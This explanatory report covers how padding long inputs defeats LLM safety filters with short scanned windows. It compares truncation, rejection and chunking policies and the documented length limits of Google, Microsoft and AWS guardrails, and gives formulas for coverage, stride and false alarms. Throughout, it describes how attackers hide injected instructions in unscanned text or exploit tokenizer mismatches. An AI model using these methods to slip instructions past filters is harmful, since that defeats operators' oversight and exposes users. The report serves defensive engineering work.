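# Long inputs as an attack on language-model safety filters: padding, scanned windows and token budgets

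## Safety filters, tokens and context windows

A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a separate model or rule set that screens the text going into or out of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model it protects is called the main model, and it acts on the text by answering the question, summarising the report or sending the email. A main model on sale in late 2026 can process the equivalent of several novels in one request, whereas a small filter can process about a page. Anyone who controls the length of an input can exploit that difference by padding it, which means adding harmless text to change how the filter handles or scores the whole.

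### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Much of what filters look for is called prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of risks, defines it as a vulnerability in which user prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The text can be invisible to human readers as long as it reaches the model. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, while in an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in material the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. According to SC Media, OWASP tied the term closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 had broadened it and separated direct from indirect injection.

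A jailbreak targets the main model's own safety training. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation of a small open filter, describes jailbreaks as malicious instructions that override a model's built-in safety features. It lists them separately from injections, which exploit untrusted data in the model's input. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as distinct techniques, though ones that can assist each other. The Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

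A filter's developers have to decide which training examples to label as attacks. Meta's filter marks a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. The filter is therefore not meant to catch a plain request for dangerous information that makes no such attempt. Its first version also had a separate label for injections, which Meta dropped because the category proved too broad to be useful. Other filters classify content by whether it is harmful, so a detection rate for one kind of filter is weak evidence about the other.

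Injection is hard to stop inside the main model. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, explains that a language model processes its input as a single sequence, and no reliable mechanism enforces a boundary between the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and a document fetched from elsewhere (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel adds that injection is more dangerous now that models work as agents, with tools that act on a user's behalf. A successful injection used to produce a bad answer, but it can now set off a chain of real actions.

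### Where filters sit

An input filter reads the prompt before the main model acts on it. An output filter reads the main model's response before it reaches the user, usually together with the question, since a reply such as "yes, twice a day" can't be understood without it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) set up their output-side tests this way in *LongGuard*, a study of how filters handle long text. They also point out that length is a problem on both sides of the main model, because models that reason step by step produce thousands of tokens of intermediate text, which may itself carry risks. In a system with tools, every page or file the model opens is also an input, and a filter that reads only the user's message misses it.

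In commercial systems, the filter can be separate from the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes two products with the same capabilities. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Anthropic releases Mythos 5 without these classifiers and only to a limited group. Developers who build on Fable 5 have to write code to handle the refusals. OpenAI lists automated checks designed to block harmful responses among the protections for its GPT-6 Astra model.

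When a safety filter intervenes, the system can pass the task to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports benchmark results in which an older model completed the task whenever the safeguards intervened, except in one test run by the software company Zapier. Zapier used no fallback and counted each intervention as a failure, which lowered the model's score. Interventions on legitimate work harm operators, which gives them a reason to avoid overly sensitive filters.

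### Tokens and context windows

Language models split text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model might split the sentence "The guardrail flagged the document." into seven tokens: *The*, *guard*, *rail*, *flagged*, *the*, *document* and the full stop. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters long, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Each model has its own vocabulary of tokens, so the same document can have different token counts in a filter and a main model.

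The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. The figure developers quote usually includes the model's answer as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the output.

The scanned window is the stretch of input that a filter reads in one pass, and for a filter it is a more useful measure than the context window. It can't be longer than the context window and is often slightly shorter. For example, a small classifier with a 512-token context window typically adds one marker token at the start of the text and one at the end, which leaves 510 tokens for content.

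### Scores and verdicts

One of the two main types of filter built on language models is a small classifier that reads a text and outputs a score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, scores the greeting "Hello, world!" at 0.001 and a message telling the model to ignore its previous instructions at 1.000. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. The right threshold is not necessarily 0.5. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, an outside developer's retrained version of Meta's filter, comes with a threshold of 0.9808, which the developer tuned to keep false alarms at or below 2% on a development set.

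Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs the filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A recall figure therefore means little without the matching false alarm rate, and Meta reports recall at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. At that setting, the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), catches 97.5% of attacks in English, and the 22-million-parameter version catches 88.7%. The first generation of the filter caught only 21.2%, even though its score on a standard measure that averages over all thresholds was nearly as high as its successor's (0.987 against 0.998). Its weakness was concentrated at low false alarm rates, where operators run their filters.

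When most traffic is harmless, even a 1% false alarm rate can make a large share of a filter's alarms wrong. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks. At Meta's figures, the 86-million-parameter filter flags 97 or 98 of the attacks and 99 harmless messages, so about half of its alarms are wrong. The 97.5% detection rate comes from Meta's private benchmark, which outsiders cannot check. On AgentDojo, a test environment for tool-using agents, Meta reports that the same filter cut attack risk by 81.2% at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. This is a different measure, but probably a better guide to what an operator would see.

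The other main type is the generative guard model, a language model further trained to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models are much larger than classifiers, and those that Chen and Wu's team tested have 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. Some write a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Like a classifier, a guard model has a threshold, though an implicit one. It gives every possible next token a numerical score before it writes one, and the verdict is "unsafe" when that word outscores "safe". Many operators never see or adjust this threshold.

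Some guard models give the operator a coarser version of this choice. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On inputs of 256 words, Chen and colleagues measured an unsafe recall of about 88% for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter generative version in strict mode, with a false alarm rate of about 15%. In loose mode, the false alarm rate fell to under 4% and recall to 56.5%.

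Because a guard model writes its verdict, it can also produce output that the surrounding software cannot parse, a failure that a scoring classifier does not have. At 32,768 words, this happened in 39.7% of outputs from one guard model, WildGuard, and 36% from another, while many of the others had almost no such outputs. A system that uses a guard model needs a rule for when it receives no readable verdict.

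### The size gap

The context windows of main models have grown quickly, while those of the small classifiers have stayed at 512 tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four models in its late-2026 line-up, including the cheapest, Haiku 5.5; older models such as Claude Opus 4.1 had 200,000. The window of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is slightly larger, and OpenAI's *Compare models* gives the same figure for the most capable model in its latest line-up.

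| Model | Role | Input length | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M and 86M) | Scoring classifier | 512-token window | Meta |
| Thirteen guard models | Mostly written verdicts | Tested on up to 32,768 words, roughly 41,000 to 55,000 tokens | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Main model | 1,000,000-token window | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Main model | 1,050,000-token window, at most 922,000 for input | OpenAI |

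The token range for the guard models was converted using Google's rule of thumb. It gives the length of the test inputs, not the size of the models' context windows. Chen and colleagues name context-window limits as one possible reason for the failures they saw at the longest lengths.

A one-million-token window is nearly 2,000 times the size of a 512-token one, though 512 tokens are enough for short messages. Speed and price explain much of the small classifiers' appeal, since a check that runs on every request has to be fast and cheap. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token pass for the larger Prompt Guard and 19.3 for the smaller. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a page from the hosting company Groq, lists the larger filter at $0.04 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5, a hundred times as much.

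### The attacker and the three limits

An attack through length requires little access. The attacker controls the content and length of some of the text that the system will process, but has no access to the system's instructions, the filter's settings or the threshold. The attacker may learn only whether the system blocked the input, and in an indirect injection perhaps not even that, because the victim sees the response. Some attackers can also obtain the filter itself. Meta lets anyone download Prompt Guard, and warns that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past it.

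Defenders cannot treat a long input as proof of bad intent, because people send contracts, transcripts and whole codebases to main models every day. Developers sell million-token context windows for that purpose.

For example, a 20,000-token document, about 12,000 to 16,000 English words, might contain one short injected instruction. The document would fill 2% of a main model's one-million-token window, so the model would process all of it. A filter that checks the input before it reaches the main model might read only 510 content tokens at a time, or about 2.5% of the document.

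Length matters for three separate limits here, and the first is how much text the filter can read at once. If the system truncates the 20,000-token document, cutting it to fit, the filter reads 510 tokens and never scans the other 19,490. Meta recommends splitting a long input into chunks and scanning them in parallel. This document would need 39 full chunks and a last one of 110 tokens.

A filter with a longer window could read the whole document in one pass, but it could still miss the injected passage. The passage is a tiny share of the text, and detection tends to fall as that share shrinks, an effect known as dilution.

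The remaining limit is the scanning budget, which is the tokens, time or money the system allows for checking one input. Forty passes use far more of that budget than one. If time runs out before the filter scores the last chunk, the system must either let the document through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

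## What a filter does with text beyond its limit

When an input is longer than the scanned window, the system can cut it to fit, reject it, or report that the filter did not read all of it. If the developer doesn't choose one of these, the software library or cloud service applies its default.

The share of an input that the filter reads is its coverage. If W is the length of the scanned window and L the length of the input, both in the filter's own tokens, then for one pass

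coverage = min(1, W/L)

The minimum keeps coverage at 100% when the input is shorter than the window. A filter that reads 510 tokens of the 20,000-token document covers 510/20,000, or 2.55%. Because the operator fixes W, an attacker can lower coverage by padding the input to raise L. One pass of the same filter would cover about 0.06% of an input that filled the 922,000 tokens GPT-6 Astra accepts.

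Coverage is close to the probability of catching an attack only if the harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the text and the filter makes no mistakes on the part it scans. But attackers choose where to put the passage. If they can work out which part the filter skips, 90% coverage may protect no better than 2.55% coverage.

### Five policies

The table shows how five common policies handle the 20,000-token document. The entries for the three kinds of truncation describe a system that forwards the original document once the filter has cleared the excerpt.

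| Policy | What the filter reads | What reaches the main model | Blind spot | What legitimate users lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the start | First 510 tokens | All 20,000 tokens | Last 19,490 tokens | Nothing they would notice |
| Keep the end | Last 510 tokens | All 20,000 tokens | First 19,490 tokens | Nothing they would notice |
| Keep both ends, drop the middle | For example, the first 255 and last 255 tokens | All 20,000 tokens | 19,490 tokens in the middle | Nothing they would notice |
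| Reject the input | Nothing | Nothing | None | The whole task |
| Report it as not fully scanned | Depends on the service | Depends on the application | Whatever the filter did not read, if the application forwards it | Time for a second check, or the task if the application blocks it |

Keeping only the start of the text is the simplest policy, and it works for short messages because the filter scans them in full. It is poorly suited to indirect injection, where the harmful instruction can be anywhere in a web page or file.

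Keeping only the end of the text suits a chat, where the newest message comes last and the filter has normally checked the others on earlier turns. It works less well when a user pastes in a long report and types a question underneath. The harmless question then takes up part of the window, and the filter doesn't check most of the report.

Cutting the middle of the input lets the filter read the opening of the report as well as the question. It still reads only 510 tokens, so coverage stays at 2.55%. The cut also joins two separate passages, which the filter scores as continuous text. Peng and colleagues (2024) truncated the middle of overlong inputs for Llama Guard 2, an early guard model from Meta, in *Rapid Response*, a study of how to block new kinds of jailbreak after seeing a few examples.

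All three kinds of truncation are easy to overlook because users still get answers, the system logs no errors, and tests with short prompts give the same results as before. The problem tends to surface only when someone tries a long text. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gabrieleai reported that an injection detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model of the BERT family, missed attacks inside almost any encyclopedia article. A maintainer replied that the limited context length of BERT models was one of the reasons. The maintainer preferred to address it with different truncation techniques during scanning, although the team also planned to try longer windows.

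Truncation probably doesn't explain the example in that complaint. The sample has fewer than 300 words, or roughly 350 to 480 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, so it would fit in a 512-token window. If the detector had a window of that size, dilution is the more likely cause. One user's example is weak evidence either way, but it shows how easily a developer can confuse text that a filter never processed with text that it processed but misclassified.

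Rejecting input over the limit prevents unscanned text from getting through, and it also reveals the limit to users. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail*, a component for websites built with the Drupal publishing software, counts characters or tokens and shows the user the message's length and the maximum. By default it checks only the last user message, so a long conversation made of short messages passes, even if the filter behind it has to read the whole conversation. The operator can change a setting to apply the limit to all messages together.

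A system that rejects inputs over 510 tokens would turn away anything longer than about 300 to 400 English words, which includes most reports and many emails. A limit of tens of thousands of tokens would affect far fewer people.

### How Google's Model Armor changed

The history of Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and responses for any main model, shows the difference between silent truncation and an explicit report. In mid-2025, its prompt-injection filter handled up to 2,000 tokens. Google Cloud warned that detection would be less accurate for longer text, but the service returned no error. An application could not tell a clean 1,000-token message from a 20,000-token document that the filter had not properly checked.

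The limits for the other filters at that time are less clear. The 28 May 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) gives a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters. The mid-2025 documentation applies that limit only to the prompt injection filter. It lists 10,000 tokens for the filters on harmful content and child sexual abuse material, and 130,000 for Sensitive Data Protection, which looks for personal and confidential data. The documentation is probably later than the 28 May entry, because it covers Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, which Google Cloud added on 8 June.

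On 28 July 2025, Google Cloud raised the prompt-injection limit to 10,000 tokens and introduced a result for incomplete scans, then called SKIP_DETECTION. On 25 August 2026, it raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, harmful content and child sexual abuse material. The prompt-injection filter could therefore scan 10% of the 20,000-token document in mid-2025, before the first increase, 50% after it and 100% after the second. A main model's one-million-token window is still about 15 times the new limit.

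The result now has the name EXECUTION_SKIPPED. According to Google Cloud, each filter returns one of three values:

| Length of the text | Filter finds a match | Filter finds no match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the limit | MATCH_FOUND | NO_MATCH_FOUND |
| Over the limit | MATCH_FOUND | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |

A match found in an overlong text is valid whatever the rest of the text contains, but a clean result covers only the part that the filter read. Model Armor therefore does not return NO_MATCH_FOUND for overlong inputs, and it attaches a message that the text exceeded the token limit.

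Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the reference for the service's full response, lists only two values for the overall match field, match and no match. An application that reads this field alone can't tell that a filter was skipped. It also needs to read the `invocationResult` field, which is SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if some did not, and FAILURE if none did.

Suppose an application submits a 100,000-token English document with no harmful content. Sensitive Data Protection can scan all of it, but the document exceeds the prompt injection filter's limit. The invocation result should be PARTIAL, while the overall match field shows no match. The application then has to check each filter's execution state to find the one that did not finish.

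An application should treat EXECUTION_SKIPPED as an unfinished check and use the attached message to decide what to do next. If the text was too long, the application can resubmit it in chunks, reject it, or forward only a portion that the filter has scanned in full. Server errors and permission problems can produce the same value, and for those a retry makes more sense. If the application sends the whole text to the main model anyway, unscanned text gets through, as it did without warning in mid-2025.

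Some settings make that mistake more likely, such as Google Cloud's option to ignore partial detector failures. An operator who turns this on to keep a service running through a brief fault should check that it does not also hide scans that Model Armor skipped because the text was too long.

Model Armor can return EXECUTION_SKIPPED even after a filter finds a match. Operators can write exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns that cancel known false alarms, but Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB of text. If a filter finds a match in a longer input and no exclusion rule covers it in that first portion, Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED because it cannot check the rules against the full text. An application that lets skipped inputs through would then forward text that the filter had matched.

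Model Armor's check for malicious web links still scans only the first 256 links in a text. Google Cloud does not describe a separate result for texts with more links than that. An application can count the links itself before relying on a clean verdict.

### Limits at Microsoft and Amazon

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for jailbreaks and injections, rejects overlong inputs. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* allows up to 10,000 characters for a prompt and up to five documents totaling 10,000 characters. Longer inputs produce an error, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*. These pages are fairly old, but TrueFoundry's *azure prompt shield* still gives the 10,000-character limit. That page, August 2026 documentation for a product that connects to the filter, says longer prompts fail unless the system splits them.

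At about four characters per token, the 20,000-token document has 80,000 characters and needs eight requests. Some gateways, programs that sit between an application and its models, split the text automatically. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes one that checks every chunk in a separate call and never truncates the text.

An error is safer than silent truncation only if the application handles it properly. If the application catches the error and continues without a verdict, the main model receives text that the filter has not checked at all.

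Other checks in the same Microsoft service have different limits. The general check for sexual, violent and hateful content accepts up to 10,000 characters, while the check for copyrighted material accepts up to 1,000 by default. A 5,000-character response would fit within the first limit but exceed the second, so an operator who runs both checks has to track the coverage of each separately.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the equivalent from Amazon's cloud business AWS, mainly limits how much text an account can check per second. The limit is measured in text units of 1,000 characters each, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a default limit for the standard version of the content filter of 200 units per second in four US regions and between 25 and 100 elsewhere.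 Customers can ask for a higher limit.

The example document would use 80 units. That is less than half a second's allowance at 200 units per second, but more than three seconds' allowance at 25.

In *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, the developer giulio-leone proposes code to split requests because Bedrock reportedly refuses more than 25,000 characters per call. The developer may have reached the rate limit rather than a separate cap on length, because 25,000 characters equals 25 text units, the lowest default allowance for one second, and AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* gives the same error code, 429, for requests that exceed an account's quotas. The application has to split the text in either case.

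Bedrock limits the length of text in contextual grounding, which checks whether a source document supports the main model's answer. The user's question can be up to one text unit long, the answer up to five, and the source up to 50 or 100, depending on the region. Customers cannot raise these limits.

| Service | Limit | The 20,000-token document | When text exceeds the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
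| Model Armor, prompt injection | 65,536 tokens | Fits in one request | MATCH_FOUND, or EXECUTION_SKIPPED if there is no match |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters per prompt, and 10,000 across up to five documents | Eight requests | Error |
| Bedrock Guardrails, standard content filter | 25 to 200 text units per second by default | 80 text units | Error when the account exceeds its quota |

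Bedrock can also report how much of a text its guardrail covered, which the other two do not appear to do. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the response can include two counts, "guarded" and "total". AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines them as the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total number in the text. An application can hold back any input for which "guarded" is less than "total". This is more reliable than calculating coverage from a documented limit, because the limit may change, as Model Armor's has repeatedly.

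### The same choice in web firewalls

Operators of web firewalls have to make the same decision. A web firewall inspects requests on their way to a website and looks for known attacks, such as hostile code in a form field. A request carries submitted data in its body, and AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall, inspects only the first part of that body. According to AWS, the limit is 8 KB for some services and 16 KB by default for others, including Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a product for AI agents. Operators can raise the 16 KB limit to 64 KB. When the firewall allows a request, AWS forwards all of it, including the part the firewall did not inspect.

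The operator chooses between three settings for oversize requests:

| Setting | What the firewall rule does | Closest filter policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Inspects the part within the limit | Keep the start |
| Match | Treats the request as an attack without inspecting it, and takes the rule's action | Reject, if the action is to block |
| No match | Treats the request as harmless under this rule without inspecting it | None; the rule reads nothing and lets the request continue |

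AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte body and a limit of 8,192 bytes. Under Continue, the firewall inspects the first 91% of the body and skips the last 808 bytes. Under Match, it doesn't inspect the body at all, but treats it as matching the rule because of its size. The firewall then applies the action the operator attached to the rule, so if that action is to allow the request, the oversize body gets through.

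In the AWS console, the operator has to pick one of the three settings. Outside the console, the default is Continue, so a team that configures its firewall through code can end up with silent truncation without choosing it.

AWS's guidelines apply well to language-model filters. For requests that must be large, AWS suggests rules that allow only those requests, while accepting that the firewall cannot inspect them completely. It advises operators who want no uninspected bytes to reach the server to block everything else over the limit. When another company maintains the inspection rules, the operator can add a size check that runs before them. A team that buys its safety filter from a vendor can likewise check input length first, without waiting for the vendor to change the filter.

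The comparison fails because blocking long inputs would disrupt a service that summarises documents more than it disrupts many websites. Many websites can do without request bodies over 8 KB, or can list the few pages that need them. A document summariser can't, because people use it for long inputs. 8 KB of English text is roughly 2,000 tokens, or a tenth of the example document.

### Characters, bytes and tokens

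Model Armor states the limits for most of its filters in tokens, Prompt Shields uses characters, and AWS WAF uses bytes. In plain English text, a character takes one byte and a token is about four characters.

The number of characters per token varies with the language and the type of text. Ordinary English averages about four, so a 10,000-character limit corresponds to about 2,500 tokens. If the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, averages only 1.5 characters per token, the same limit corresponds to about 6,700 tokens. This can happen with languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training data, and with code or strings of numbers. A 510-token pass covers about 2,040 characters of ordinary English, but only 765 characters of text that averages 1.5 characters per token.

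An application that checks length only in characters can therefore miss text that exceeds the filter's token limit. Google Cloud equates Model Armor's 65,536 tokens with approximately 262,144 characters. At 1.5 characters per token, a text of that length has about 175,000 tokens, so it would pass a character check even though the limit covers only 37.5% of it.

A limit set in bytes allows fewer characters in some languages than in others. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, most Chinese and Japanese characters take three bytes and an emoji typically takes four or more. Model Armor's documented 130,000-token limit for Sensitive Data Protection is actually a 0.5 MB limit, which Google converts to tokens at the English rate. That is enough for more than 500,000 English letters but only about 175,000 Chinese characters. The difference in tokens is smaller because Chinese uses more tokens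 per character. At 1.5 characters per token, 175,000 characters are about 117,000 tokens.

Even "character" has more than one meaning. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* bills text in records of up to 1,000 Unicode characters, but Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, can represent the same visible letter in more than one way. The "é" in "café" can be stored as a single symbol, which makes the word four Unicode characters and five bytes, or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which makes it five characters and six bytes. Google Cloud reports the position of each piece of sensitive data in both bytes and Unicode characters, and an application that confuses the two will cut or mask the wrong part of a non-English text.

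Language also affects how well a filter works on the text it does read. Google Cloud has tested Model Armor's prompt-injection filter in nine languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Passing a full scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a text in an untested language than for one in English. Model Armor also appears to translate at least some non-English requests before scanning them, since Google Cloud announced improvements to that translation process in March 2026. If so, the filter checks a translation rather than the original text that the main model receives.

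### One text, two tokenizers

A filter can miss text if its tokenizer produces more tokens than the main model's tokenizer does. Suppose an application uses the main model's tokenizer to cut a document into pieces of 510 tokens, and the filter's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same words. Each piece is then 612 tokens to the filter. If the filter keeps only the first 510, it drops the last 102 tokens of every piece, or one sixth of the document, but the application still records the whole document as checked.

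The remedy is to count tokens with the tokenizer of the component that has the limit. Drupal's length check lets the operator choose the tokenizer, and its example uses the one for GPT-4. That tokenizer is right for keeping a conversation within GPT-4's window, but it may give the wrong count for a small classifier that screens the conversation. If a hosted filter's tokenizer isn't available, the operator can leave a margin below the documented limit and check the result codes.

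Tokenizers also affect detection within the window. Research in 2025 on the TokenBreak attack showed that small changes to a text can make a filter misclassify it because of how the filter's tokenizer splits words, while the main model still responds to the intended meaning.

A partial defence is to normalise the text, which means converting different encodings of the same content to one standard form. This can turn both versions of "café" into the same sequence of characters and remove invisible symbols that serve no purpose. The system should normalise the text once, before it counts tokens, because doing so can change the length. It should then give the result to both the filter and the main model.

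If only the filter normalises the text, it scores a cleaned version that the main model never receives. Its classification may still be right, but the main model may interpret the original differently. If the filter receives the raw text and the main model receives a cleaned version, the cleaning may reveal an instruction that the filter did not detect. Giving the filter and the main model the same text removes both problems, although their tokenizers will still split it differently.

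Normalisation can also damage legitimate content. One of the standard Unicode forms turns "x²" into "x2", which changes the meaning of a formula. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of words, so deleting every invisible character introduces spelling mistakes. A careful operator would choose a mild form for general use, test it on code and all its users' languages, and keep the original file for display and download.

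### Giving the main model only scanned text

Truncation creates blind spots because the main model receives text that the filter hasn't scanned. An operator can remove them by giving the main model only text that the filter has scanned. The safest way to do this is to send the main model the same normalised text that the filter scored, rather than the original file. For an agent, this restriction also applies to web pages, files and tool results.

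Under this rule, the filter scans all the text that reaches the main model. Padding can still push a harmful passage out of the scanned window, but this also removes it from the main model's input, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing where the system cuts. The operator can verify from logs that the rule was followed by checking that AWS's two character counts are equal or that Google's invocation result is SUCCESS. For Google's link check, the operator also needs to count the links.

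The rule guarantees that an attack cannot succeed by keeping text out of the filter, but it does not make the filter more accurate. Dilution can still make the filter miss a harmful passage that it has processed. If the system scans a long document in chunks, the filter processes every token but may never process two related sentences together.

The cost depends on how the operator handles a document that doesn't fit:

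- **Truncate it for both.** The main model receives 510 of the 20,000 tokens. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, the answer will be based on the first page or so, and the user may not realise it. The application needs to tell the user which part it used, or the security measure becomes a source of wrong answers.
- **Reject it.** The user gets no answer but knows why. This is the better choice when a partial answer would be misleading, as with contracts and medical records.
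- **Scan all of it in chunks.** The user gets the full service, and the operator pays for 40 passes instead of one.

Rejecting or splitting text beyond the limit is much more practical when the scanned window is large. Model Armor's 65,536 tokens hold roughly 39,000 to 52,000 English words, enough for most reports in a single request. A service with that limit could apply the rule and inconvenience few people outside specialised work such as reviewing codebases. A service that relies on a 512-token classifier has to split almost every document.

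Google Cloud's filter skips any file or image over 4 MB, although the main model may well accept it. An application that follows the rule has to either extract the text and scan it separately or keep the file from the main model.

Some operators may find the rule too strict for low-risk tasks. A weaker version lets the main model read the unscanned remainder but turns off its tools, so an injected instruction can't make it send an email or delete a file. The model could still produce a false summary or a harmful answer, so this version suits a private reading assistant better than a service whose output goes to other people or programs.

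## Scanning long text in pieces

A system can scan a whole document with a short-window filter by splitting the document into chunks, scoring each chunk and combining the scores into one verdict. The operator chooses how long the chunks are, how much text neighbouring chunks share, and which pattern of scores triggers an alarm. These choices affect which attacks the filter catches and how many harmless documents it flags.

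### Disjoint chunks and overlapping windows

The simplest way to split a text is into disjoint chunks, which share no tokens. The filter reads every token once, but it scores each chunk without the text on either side. In the 20,000-token document, the first of the 40 chunks ends at token 510. If a sentence starts at token 500, its first 11 tokens are in that chunk and the rest are in the next, so the filter never scores the whole sentence together.

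Cuts can also cause false alarms. A security handbook might introduce a quoted attack with the words "Never obey a message like this one". If the cut comes just after those words, the next chunk opens with the quotation and nothing marks it as an example.

Overlapping windows reduce both problems, because each window starts before the previous one ends. *SusFactor*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes how a commercial injection and jailbreak classifier from the vendor 0DIN does this:

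1. The tokenizer converts the whole text into tokens without truncating it.
2. If the text has 510 tokens or fewer, the classifier scores it in one pass.
3. If the text is longer, the software creates windows of 510 tokens, each starting 460 tokens after the one before. This distance is the stride, and neighbouring windows share the remaining 50 tokens.
4. The classifier gives each window a probability of being suspicious.
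5. The highest probability becomes the score for the whole input. By default, a single window at 0.5 or above is enough to flag it.

In the example document, the first window holds tokens 1 to 510, the second holds tokens 461 to 970, and the last starts at token 19,781. The number of windows follows from the length of the text. The first window covers W tokens, and each later one adds up to s new tokens, where s is the stride. For a text of L tokens that doesn't fit in one window,

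number of windows = ceil((L − W)/s) + 1

where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Here (20,000 − 510)/460 is about 42.4, which rounds up to 43, and the first window makes 44. That is four more passes than with disjoint chunks.

A filter in F5's AI gateway, documented in *Prompt Injection*, uses overlapping chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, with a default of 128. At the default size, the example document needs at least 157 chunks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open guard model from Astroware AI, describes a stride of half the window as giving high coverage. It estimates about four passes for a 10,000-token input with a 4,096-token window and a 2,048-token stride, which matches the formula.

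An operator can change the stride without retraining the filter, but changing the window length is riskier. Astroware trained HaloGuard on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so a 4,096-token window would give the model texts more than three times as long as any training example.

### How long a passage can be and still fit in one window

Overlap guarantees that any sufficiently short passage appears whole in at least one window. Suppose the passage is an unbroken run of m tokens. Windows start every s tokens, so the last window to start at or before the passage begins at most s − 1 tokens ahead of it. In that worst case, W − (s − 1) tokens of the window remain when the passage begins, and the passage fits if

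m ≤ W − s + 1

With SusFactor's settings, the longest passage guaranteed to fit whole in one window is 510 − 460 + 1, or 51 tokens. If a 52-token passage runs from token 460 to token 511, the first window ends at token 510 and lacks the passage's last token, while the second starts at token 461 and lacks its first.

Fifty-one tokens are about 30 to 40 English words, or a sentence or two, by Google's rule of thumb. Disjoint chunks have a stride equal to the window length, so only a single-token passage is guaranteed to fall entirely within one chunk. They would split a 51-token passage at a random position about 10% of the time.

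Some injected instructions are longer than that. Those in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, range from one short sentence to about 130 words, which is roughly 160 to 220 tokens. To guarantee that at least one window contains a whole passage of m tokens, an operator can set the stride to at most s = W − m + 1. For a 220-token passage, that is at most 291 tokens.

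| Stride | Windows for 20,000 tokens | Longest passage certain to fit in one window | Average number of times the filter reads each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510 (disjoint) | 40 | 1 token | 1.0 |
| 460 (SusFactor) | 44 | 51 tokens | 1.1 |
| 291 | 68 | 220 tokens | 1.8 |
| 128 | 154 | 383 tokens | 4.0 |

The filter may still catch a passage that no single window contains in full. When a passage is split across two consecutive windows, both contain the overlapping tokens, so the two parts add up to the passage's length plus the overlap, and one window must contain at least half that total. With a 50-token overlap, a 220-token instruction always has at least 135 tokens in a single window, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise it. A modest overlap is probably sufficient for an attack in one place, and a much shorter stride mainly adds passes.

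### How false alarms add up

Every extra window is another chance to flag a harmless document by mistake. Let a be the false alarm rate for one window and N the number of windows. If errors in different windows are independent, the filter correctly passes all N windows of a harmless document with probability (1 − a)^N. Under the rule "flag the document if any window is flagged",

false alarm rate per document = 1 − (1 − a)^N

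The table applies this to the example document and to the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts, both with SusFactor's window and stride.

| False alarm rate per window | 20,000 tokens (44 windows) | 922,000 tokens (2,005 windows) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.023% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 1% | 36% | Over 99.9% |

To keep false alarms at 1% of 20,000-token documents, the operator needs a per-window false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/44), or about 0.023%, which is one in roughly 4,400 harmless windows. The same threshold would still flag more than a third of the longest inputs, so a service that accepts very different lengths may need a different threshold for each range.

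A threshold that strict also misses more attacks. Meta reports recall for Llama Prompt Guard 2 at a false alarm rate more than 40 times higher, so its figures don't show how many attacks the filter would catch at 0.023%.

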